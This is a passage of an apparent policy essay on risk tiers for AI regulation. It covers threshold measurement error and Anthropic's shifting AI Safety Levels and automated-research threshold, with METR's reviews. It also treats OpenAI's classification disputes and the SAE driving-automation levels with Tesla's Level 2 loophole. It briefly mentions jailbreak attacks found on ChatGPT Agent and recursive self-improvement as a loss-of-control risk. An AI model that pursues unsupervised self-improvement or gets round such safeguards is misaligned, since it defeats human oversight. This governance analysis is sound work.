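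This scheme handles the design tool better than the Institute's. It lists biological design as a high-consequence field, so the tool would get a high tier despite being narrow. The administrator agent would also rank high because it has lasting authority to act without approval. The chatbot's tier would depend largely on its results in tests for dangerous abilities.

But taking the maximum discards the reason a system is in a high tier, and equally dangerous systems can need different safeguards. Tier 3 rules restrict access to vetted organisations and prohibit publishing the weights. These rules make sense for the design tool. They do little about the administrator agent, whose modest model may already be available to anyone. Its owner needs to keep backups and narrow the agent's permissions.

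The two-version release causes a similar problem. Both versions have frontier capability, so both would be in Tier 3, and the developer apparently couldn't offer even the safeguarded version to the public. Better safeguards can widen access within a tier but can't move a system below the tier its capability indicates. Some regulators may want to be this strict, while others would consider it excessive if the public version's safeguards worked well.

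Using the maximum also produces more false alarms as axes are added. If each of four axes has a 10% chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in the top tier, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. This may be acceptable if the top tier triggers more testing, but it would do more harm if the top tier triggers a ban on public access.

### Profiles without a total score

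*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on each of four axes and does not combine the ratings. The axes are autonomy, generality, goal complexity (how far an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them) and efficacy (how much it can change its environment).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
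|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. They use each rating for a different purpose. Autonomy guides how closely people should supervise an agent, and efficacy guides which safety controls it needs. Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps a regulator decide whether rules for one industry are enough. They recommend reassessing agents regularly, since new tools can change an agent's profile even when its underlying model stays the same.

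Efficacy is close to affordances, but it also includes how much control the agent has. An assessor combines the agent's influence with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. The administrator agent doesn't clearly fit any of these, because it changes real records without going through a person or touching a physical object, so two assessors could easily rate it differently. A category for direct digital action would fix this.

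A more serious gap for safety duties is that the profiles don't rate dangerous capabilities. The design tool would score low on all four scales because it barely counts as an agent. The omission isn't a mistake, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out to describe agents, but a regulator using the profiles would need to add a rating for dangerous capabilities.

With that addition, separate ratings seem better for law than a total. A high rating for dangerous biology could trigger filters and checks on users, while extensive access could trigger backups and limits on deletion. Nobody would have to decide whether the design tool or the administrator agent is worse overall. The main exception is loss of control, where the danger comes from a combination. A law could handle this the way Anthropic's threshold for AI systems in high-stakes settings does, by requiring heavy reliance, extensive access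 and moderate ability together.

### Tiers based on expected harm

Caputo and colleagues propose measuring risk more directly, with tiers based on the harm a system is expected to cause. A regulator would limit the likelihood of harm at each level of severity. In their illustration, a regulator might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance.

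In principle, this places all four test cases correctly. The design tool's tier would depend on how many people could turn its designs into weapons, so a tool on a public website would rank above the same tool in a guarded laboratory. The chatbot's tier would reflect the information it can provide and who uses it. The administrator agent would rank high because a damaging mistake is likely, but would drop if the company added reliable backups. The public and vetted versions of the frontier model would get separate estimates based on their users and safeguards.

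A developer could also choose how to reduce the risk. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a developer may use any mix of safeguards that brings the estimated harm down to an acceptable level. This rewards cheaper and more effective safeguards, but only if somebody can measure their effect. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards, which may be better while methods for measuring their effect are immature, or if the regulator doesn't trust the developer to balance cost against risk.

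One objection is that the estimates are too uncertain. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic attack per year, and three competent assessors estimate the chance at 1 in 50, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100,000. The model's tier then depends on which assessor the company hires. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some estimates would have "unacceptably large error bars". They consider the severity of loss of control especially hard to estimate, and think damage to fundamental rights may not be measurable this way.

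Where estimates of expected harm are unreliable, one proposal is for the regulator to describe representative scenarios and base the tiers on how much of a scenario has already happened. If that is also impossible, the tiers would measure capabilities. Expected harm would therefore work best for risks such as cybercrime, where many past attacks provide a baseline and minor incidents are likely to come before major ones, and worst for unprecedented catastrophes, which are the main reason for having many of these tiers.

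Safety buffers would help with borderline cases. If a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator could treat a model as over the 1-in-1,000 limit once its estimated risk reached 1 in 10,000. Caputo and colleagues want larger buffers in higher tiers, where a mistake would be worse. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the limit would fall to 1 in a million. Almost every capable model might exceed that, so the result would depend on the size of the buffer rather than on differences in estimated risk.

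Defenders of expected harm can reply that other tiers also depend on an estimate of harm but leave it unstated. A company that requires filters above a certain virology score has implicitly decided that the risk just below that score is acceptable without them. Leaving out the estimate makes that judgement harder for outsiders to challenge without making it more certain. A combined score leaves even more unstated, because its weights are also judgements about how much each property contributes to harm.

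This reply is right that nobody can avoid estimating risk, but that doesn't mean each model's tier should depend on a new estimate. A regulator can use a single public estimate to set a capability threshold in advance, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Requiring a new estimate for every release would give developers a chance each time to argue for a lower one.

The case for using expected harm directly is much stronger for ordinary accidents. A company with an administrator agent can record how often the agent makes mistakes, test how many its reviewers catch, and calculate what each lost record would cost. A rule could require backups or human approval once the expected monthly loss passed a fixed amount, and an auditor could check the company's figures against its records.

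## Why discrete tiers lead to disputes over where a model falls

Whatever property a tier scheme measures, it needs thresholds, and two nearly identical models on either side of a threshold can trigger very different duties. People therefore have a reason to argue about any model near a threshold. If the threshold is vaguely worded, they may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it covers the model. If the wording is exact, the measurement may still be wrong. Whoever classifies the model may also benefit from putting it in one tier rather than another.

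Disputes caused by vague wording, measurement error and companies' interests need different remedies. More testing won't settle what "significantly" means, and clarifying the definition won't make a company want its model placed in a higher tier.

Vague wording can lead to disputes even when a danger is well studied. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic training. Suppose a model raises their chance of success from 10% to 14% in a trial. Two assessors could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the increase is significant. Companies also word their thresholds differently, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed one, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues. The paper proposes common thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, based on expected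 harm. Common wording would make companies easier to compare, but assessors would still disagree about the expected harm.

Developers usually classify their own models, and a higher tier can delay a release or add costs. A developer may also design a product to stay just below a threshold, as carmakers can with the levels of driving automation. But developers sometimes prefer a higher tier because they can use it to advertise a model as powerful.

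### A threshold of 50 and a test with an error of 5

Even an honest tester with an exact threshold will often put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose a duty applies to models with a true score of at least 50, and the test's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that a model scores below the cutoff is

P(score < cutoff) = Φ((cutoff − true score) / 5)

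where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A model truly at 53 is 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, so the test misses it 27% of the time. The tester can reduce such misses by triggering the duty at a lower score.

| Cutoff used | Model truly at 53 is missed | Model truly at 47 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 27% |
| 46 | 8% | 58% |
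| 42 | 1% | 84% |

A cutoff of 42 almost eliminates misses at 53, but it imposes the duty on most models at 47, which don't need it. The better cutoff depends on how much harm each mistake does. If models at 47 and 53 are equally common, 42 is better than 50 once a miss does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if the miss could help someone start a pandemic and the false alarm only means running a filter, but much harder to meet if the duty is to stop selling the model.

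Repeating the test also helps, but only with random error. The average of four independent runs has a standard deviation of 2.5, which cuts the rate of each kind of mistake at a cutoff of 50 from 27% to about 12%. If the testers use poor tools and every run comes out six points too low, the average for a model truly at 53 will settle near 47, and more runs will make the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

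A developer can also exploit random error. If it tests the model at 53 three times and reports only the lowest score, it has a 62% chance of getting at least one result below 50. A rule should therefore fix the number of runs and how to combine their scores before testing starts.

### The rise and retreat of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's experience shows how these problems can gradually weaken a tier scheme. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The levels classified both models and safeguards, so an ASL-2 model needed ASL-2 protections and a more dangerous ASL-3 model would need stricter ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

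The analogy with biosafety was always imperfect. A laboratory usually knows which germ it has, but a developer has to discover what a new model can do, using tests that may miss some of its capabilities. A model can also become more capable when somebody writes better software for it, unlike a germ.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to classify models and used the term only for sets of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. A model could then need strict safeguards because of one ability, without being classed as dangerous overall. Anthropic also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

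In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This seems right, because a model may become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research, or the other way round, so there is no natural point at which it reaches "level 4" in everything.

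Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Earlier that month, it had also narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only some sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak of the product than through theft of the model. The argument is reasonable, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

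In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using ASLs for future capabilities in the third version of its policy. It still uses the term for safeguards it already has, but it now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for models that don't exist yet. The policy instead describes the argument about risk that a developer should be able to make for those models.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced the new version, it said one reason for the change was that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. It called the situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high.

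Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. If a trial takes eight months and a company releases a better model every three, the results will describe a model at least two generations old. A longer trial with more people would give more precise results, but the model tested would be even older by the time it finished. This kind of measurement error may therefore persist however much a company spends on testing.

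Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, it could apply its own safeguards as a precaution, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for imposing them on everyone else.

Anthropic abandoned the higher levels partly because of ambiguity and partly because it feared that it could not meet their requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Critics can fairly reply that it removed a commitment before it became burdensome. Both descriptions fit the facts, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each consideration mattered.

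### What counts as doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been even harder to apply. It is meant to identify the start of rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if automated research is probably causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

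Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The doubling is measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

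If the rate of progress doubles, developers make two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if they normally make training nine times more effective each year, through more compute and better algorithms, doubling the rate would make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress is a much higher standard than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much. Cotra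 raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The threshold is less exact than the number two makes it look. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Someone also has to choose an index of overall capabilities and a baseline period, and decide what "plausibly" and "substantially" require.

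Anthropic has revised the wording twice since the February rewrite. In April 2026, it changed how it would decide whether the threshold was met. It considered the update mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools but continues at its old speed with them. In that case, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

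This fits the aim of detecting runaway progress. But half the progress of a company in that position would come from AI systems, which is a good reason to supervise them more closely whether or not progress is accelerating. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The verdicts before November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. The report relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse answer options, and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed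 up research a great deal before fully automating it.

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend, and the company attributed the gain to its human researchers. The dispute had shifted from whether progress was faster to what had caused it, which is harder to measure.

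By August, the public version of the next risk report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

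The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but a scheme with a single cutoff at 2 turns it into a yes or a no, and the public version reported the no. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed what they call an early warning threshold, though they agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

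On 1 September, Anthropic described the effect of Mythos 5.1 on research as "in line with current trends". This description does little to show whether the threshold has been met. If the current trend is already twice the old one, a model in line with it is evidence of a doubled rate.

### Two verdicts in two days

In late October, Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public sale of its shares. It amended the document twice in November and changed its position on the threshold each time.

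| Date (2026) | Document | What it reported about automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened once; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model had |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Capabilities were probably improving about twice as fast as before |
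| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the first of two amendments. The second amendment bases its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on observations of current models. It also drops the earlier statement that no current model exceeds the threshold. Zinner compared the three versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

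Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy supports this reading, since it lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects. That provision makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late.

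The two verdicts also reveal a flaw in the threshold. Testers can assess whether Mythos 5.2 could replace all the researchers, because that is something a model could do. METR (2026), in an evaluation based mainly on observations from September, thought this unlikely, and Anthropic agreed in its system card. But the pace of progress depends on a whole company's models, staff and computers, so a system card can't clearly answer whether one model has doubled it.

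Others thought the threshold had already been met. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded this from the public version on 6 November. Mowshowitz objected to the system card's verdict, noting that METR's estimate of 1.9 had appeared only days earlier. He describes Anthropic's threshold decisions in general as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement, but he adds that the judgements are usually good.

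Competent people could disagree about which side of the line at 2 Anthropic falls on, because METR's estimates fall on both sides of it. Its central estimate was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

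The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone limited to released models would have had a weaker case that the threshold had been met, and only the company decides which models to release.

Anthropic had mixed incentives. A company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk, which encourages it to disclose early. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted that sceptics also suspected marketing, since a prospectus that announces self-improving AI may attract investors. A system card has different readers and may affect which safeguards a model needs. None of this shows that either verdict was dishonest, but it is awkward that the stronger one appeared in the document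 written for investors.

### What the determination changed

The determination seems to have had little immediate effect on Anthropic's duties. Once the threshold is met, the company's policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic alignment checks of its models, and internal testing that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. It also calls for outside review of risk reports on this work. But Anthropic had already listed most of these projects as goals in February, when it did not think it had met the threshold. The stricter standards, such as protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, are among the policy's non-binding recommendations for the industry.

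The firmest duty is a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. The November determination rests on future models and the company's overall pace, so it may not make any existing model highly capable. Anthropic could then have met the threshold without triggering the review.

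Another commitment might apply sooner. If Anthropic will "imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. To apply this condition, Anthropic has to be confident about its competitors' progress, which is probably harder to judge than its own.

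In the first amendment, Anthropic said it was considering a change to the policy to keep people in control of developing frontier models, according to IT之家. In the second, it said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. The threshold took three versions to define and nine months to apply, and the main result was a promise of further analysis. Much of the argument about where the threshold falls would matter more if the policy were clearer about what happens once a model crosses it.

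### OpenAI's disputes

OpenAI has also had to classify models without clear evidence. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The decision brought stricter safeguards and closer testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on the system, all since patched, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

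A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was mainly about the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI denied this. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were required only for models that combined High cyber ability with the ability to act independently over long periods.

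The dispute was over which duties came with the model's cybersecurity tier, not the tier itself, so a more accurate hacking test would not have settled it. The law made the wording more important because a company that breaks a legally binding framework risks a penalty, not just the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise.

### Acting before the answer is certain

The simplest remedy is the precautionary default that Anthropic uses for CB-1, under which the developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. This worked fairly well because Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. The default is much less attractive when the duty is expensive. A company that had to halt its research whenever it couldn't rule out a doubled pace would probably work hard to argue that it could.

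A buffer applies the same idea to a score. In the earlier example, the buffer is the gap between the danger threshold of 50 and the cutoff of 42. It moves disputes to models that score near the cutoff, such as 41 or 43, where mistakes do less harm. A model truly at 42 is eight points below the danger threshold, so whether it triggers the duty hardly matters.

The harder problem is choosing the buffer's size. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The company removed it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Nobody could justify exactly six, but removing the buffer sets its size to zero unless something else leaves a margin, and zero is harder to justify. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how further improvements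 would affect a model's scores, which are more flexible but much harder for outsiders to check.

An early checkpoint makes false alarms less burdensome, because crossing it leads to more tests instead of the full duty. Suppose a model that scores at least 42 must take four further tests, and the duty applies if its average score on those four is at least 50. If all the errors are independent, this procedure misses a model whose true score is 53 about 13% of the time and wrongly imposes the duty on a model whose true score is 47 about 10% of the time. Both figures are less than half those for a single test with a cutoff of 50. A regulator more worried about misses could lower the second cutoff too.

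But the extra tests take time, so the developer should delay the release or apply temporary safeguards until they finish. Otherwise the developer could use a checkpoint to postpone the duty. Anthropic's policy notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding duties, might be sensible for automated research. A checkpoint at 1.5 times the old pace would have been useful in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 system card put the acceleration at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, so the company could have begun preparing while it was still arguing about whether the pace had doubled.

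### Who decides, and on what evidence

A written safety argument replaces a single score with a case that the risk is acceptable. It can draw on test results, safeguards, surveys and expert opinion, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. This suits the zone of ambiguity, where no one test is decisive, but it also gives the developer more choice over which evidence to emphasize. As Anthropic acknowledges, one company's view of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. The February report was such an argument, and METR considered it inadequate even though its conclusion was right. A written argument therefore needs a critical reviewer who can reject it.

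Having an outside party classify the model is the most direct way to address a conflict of interest. METR caught the missing survey answer and pointed out how close the private estimate was to two. Anthropic had no strong incentive to emphasise either point. For its November assessment, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the company for more than eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models.

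Even so, Anthropic controlled what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning, and METR had no power to declare the threshold met. A regulator could fix both problems by reading the full evidence in confidence and making the decision itself.

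Using outside evaluators to classify models can reduce the risk that doubts are consistently resolved in the developer's favour, but it does not remove measurement error. METR had unusually good access and still produced an interval that included the threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to offend it.

### Gradual duties and bright lines

If small differences cause disputes because large duties depend on them, one answer is to make the duties rise gradually. Suppose a company must spend $10 million on security once a model scores 50. A model at 51 then costs it $10 million more than one at 49, which gives it a strong reason to dispute the score. If the required spending instead rises by $1 million a point between 45 and 55, the model at 49 costs $4 million and the one at 51 costs $6 million. A two-point error then matters much less, and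 the incentive to game the test is much weaker.

Some duties can scale gradually. A regulator can vary how many hours outsiders spend attacking a model, what share of its traffic the developer reviews, or how many employees can access the weights. Other duties, such as a duty not to publish a model's weights, are all or nothing. With gradual duties, there is also no point at which everyone can see that something important has changed, so a company could reach serious danger through small steps that each seem reasonable.

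The argument for bright lines is that they create such a moment. A company can prepare for a fixed line, and outsiders can tell whether it kept its promise. Anthropic says its original thresholds forced it to develop better filters for biological weapons, because it had told staff that a model could not launch without them. A duty to "take appropriate care" would have been easier to postpone. Every remedy that adds judgement also gives a company under pressure another chance to persuade itself that the duty doesn't apply yet.

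A numerical threshold is clear only if people can measure the quantity. Training compute provides a fairly clear threshold because developers can count operations, though it tracks risk poorly. "Double the rate of progress" is also a numerical threshold, but Anthropic and its reviewers spent months unable to agree whether it had been met.

Bright lines work better in the procedure. A rule can specify who runs the tests, how many times, with what tools and by what date, and which safeguards apply if the model's tier is still unclear by then. It can require cheap safeguards, such as filters on a few dangerous subjects, whenever the developer can't rule out the danger. For expensive ones, an early checkpoint could trigger an outside review with a deadline of, say, 60 days. If the reviewer still couldn't decide by then, the developer would have to apply the safeguards until better evidence justified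 removing them, so it would gain nothing by prolonging the uncertainty.

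## What the driving-automation levels teach

Lawmakers attached duties to numbered levels of driving automation years before they did anything similar for AI models. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its six levels in January 2014, and American regulators and carmakers soon adopted them. Morris and colleagues took from these levels the idea of dividing the path to AGI into stages, and the scales of autonomy for AI agents are similar in form. The driving levels are therefore some of the best evidence of what happens when the law attaches duties to a technical scale.

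### What the levels measure

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, revised 2021) defines the levels. It classifies a driving feature by who performs the driving task, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it, and it excludes choosing a destination.

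| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Takeover if the system can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | driver | driver | driver | an ordinary car, even with automatic emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | system does one, driver does the other | driver | driver | a car with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2: partial | system | driver | driver | a Tesla with Autopilot |
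| 3: conditional | system | system | a person, when asked | an Audi with the traffic-jam feature that the company announced as Level 3 |
| 4: high | system | system | system | a Waymo robotaxi |
| 5: full | system | system | system | none in service |

Automatic emergency braking alone leaves a car at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly and notice problems without a warning. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive when the system alerts them. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so a robotaxi that can't continue must bring itself to a safe stop.

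A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which can include particular streets, types of road, speeds, weather and daylight. Levels 1 to 4 have limited domains, while a Level 5 car could go anywhere a typical skilled driver could.

The levels combine two separate axes, the person's role and the operating conditions, which SAE International acknowledges it did for simplicity. As a result, the level alone is a poor measure of how advanced a system is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

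The levels also describe individual features rather than whole cars. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 valet parking, and be at Level 0 when the driver turns them all off.

### A vocabulary based on the maker's intent

SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". They impose no requirements, and calling a feature Level 3 does not indicate whether it is safe. But SAE hoped the levels would help lawmakers define the scope of their rules, and lawmakers did use them.

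The manufacturer assigns the level according to the role it intends the driver to have. SAE International explains that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A car designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still supposed to take over.

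A higher automation level does not mean a safer car. SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and don't rank the features by merit. More automation can be more dangerous if a person still has to supervise it. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman compares a car that stops at half of all stop signs with one that stops at 999 in a row and then runs the thousandth. The first car's driver will probably stay ready to brake, while the second car's driver will have stopped paying attention to stop signs long before then.

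Suppose the first driver misses one failure in 1,000 and the second misses nine in ten. Over 1,000 stop signs, the first car would run 0.5 on average (500 failures × 0.001) and the second 0.9 (1 failure × 0.9). These invented numbers show how a system that fails 500 times less often could still cause more crashes.

### The Level 2 loophole

Many American states regulate automated vehicles only at Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company can avoid those laws by calling its system Level 2, meaning that a human supervises it. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he accused the industry of using it to test autonomous vehicles on public roads without oversight. An inspector can't easily tell a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver from a Level 2 car, since both have a person who watches and intervenes.

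The best-documented case is Tesla's in California. Tesla sold a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD) and let selected drivers try a beta version that drove on city streets under their supervision. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in a November 2020 letter that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. In a second letter that December, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so even the final release would be Level 2, as The Deep Dive reported.

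In a call on 9 March 2021, Tesla's staff said they were "firmly in L2", according to notes released by the California DMV (2021). Tesla's pilot then had 824 vehicles, most with employees as participants, and was about to double in size. DMV officials asked about public messages from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that cars would be capable of Level 5 by the end of the year. A Tesla engineer replied that this did not match engineering reality. The engineer said the cars would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach higher levels. The pilot's cars had driven about 153,000 miles in total.

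This answer treated the levels as a measure of reliability, which they are not. Under J3016, a Level 4 prototype could need help every ten miles, while a Level 2 car could need it only every million. The DMV nevertheless wrote to Tesla on 21 April, recording the company's statement that the feature was Level 2. The letter added that Tesla would seek permits if it developed features "characterized as" Level 3 or higher. In practice, this let Tesla decide when its duties would begin.

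Under those duties, Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies used professionally trained test drivers and reported every crash and every time a system failed or needed a human to intervene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). If California had classified Tesla's cars as autonomous, the company would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, including those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

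In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2021) argued that California's testing rules already applied to Tesla's FSD. He distinguished what a developer assumes its system can do now from what it hopes the system will eventually do. FSD was then a driver-assistance system, but Tesla was developing it into an automated one, and it told its beta testers to watch the road and be ready to take over, much as California law requires of test drivers. Under the revised J3016, a feature that its maker intends to be Level 4 when finished should not be called Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it, which supports Smith's argument. However, California's regulations cited an older version of J3016 that did not contain this sentence.

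Tesla could reply that it had told the DMV in writing that the finished product would be Level 2. Smith's answer relied on the product's name, the "beta" label and Musk's public statements. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, relied instead on what the software could do, and urged states to classify it as Level 3 or 4. Smith's reading of Tesla's aims seems more natural, but the dispute shows why intent is a poor legal test. Tesla's marketing and letters pointed to different intentions, and nobody could tell which one Tesla held by examining the car.

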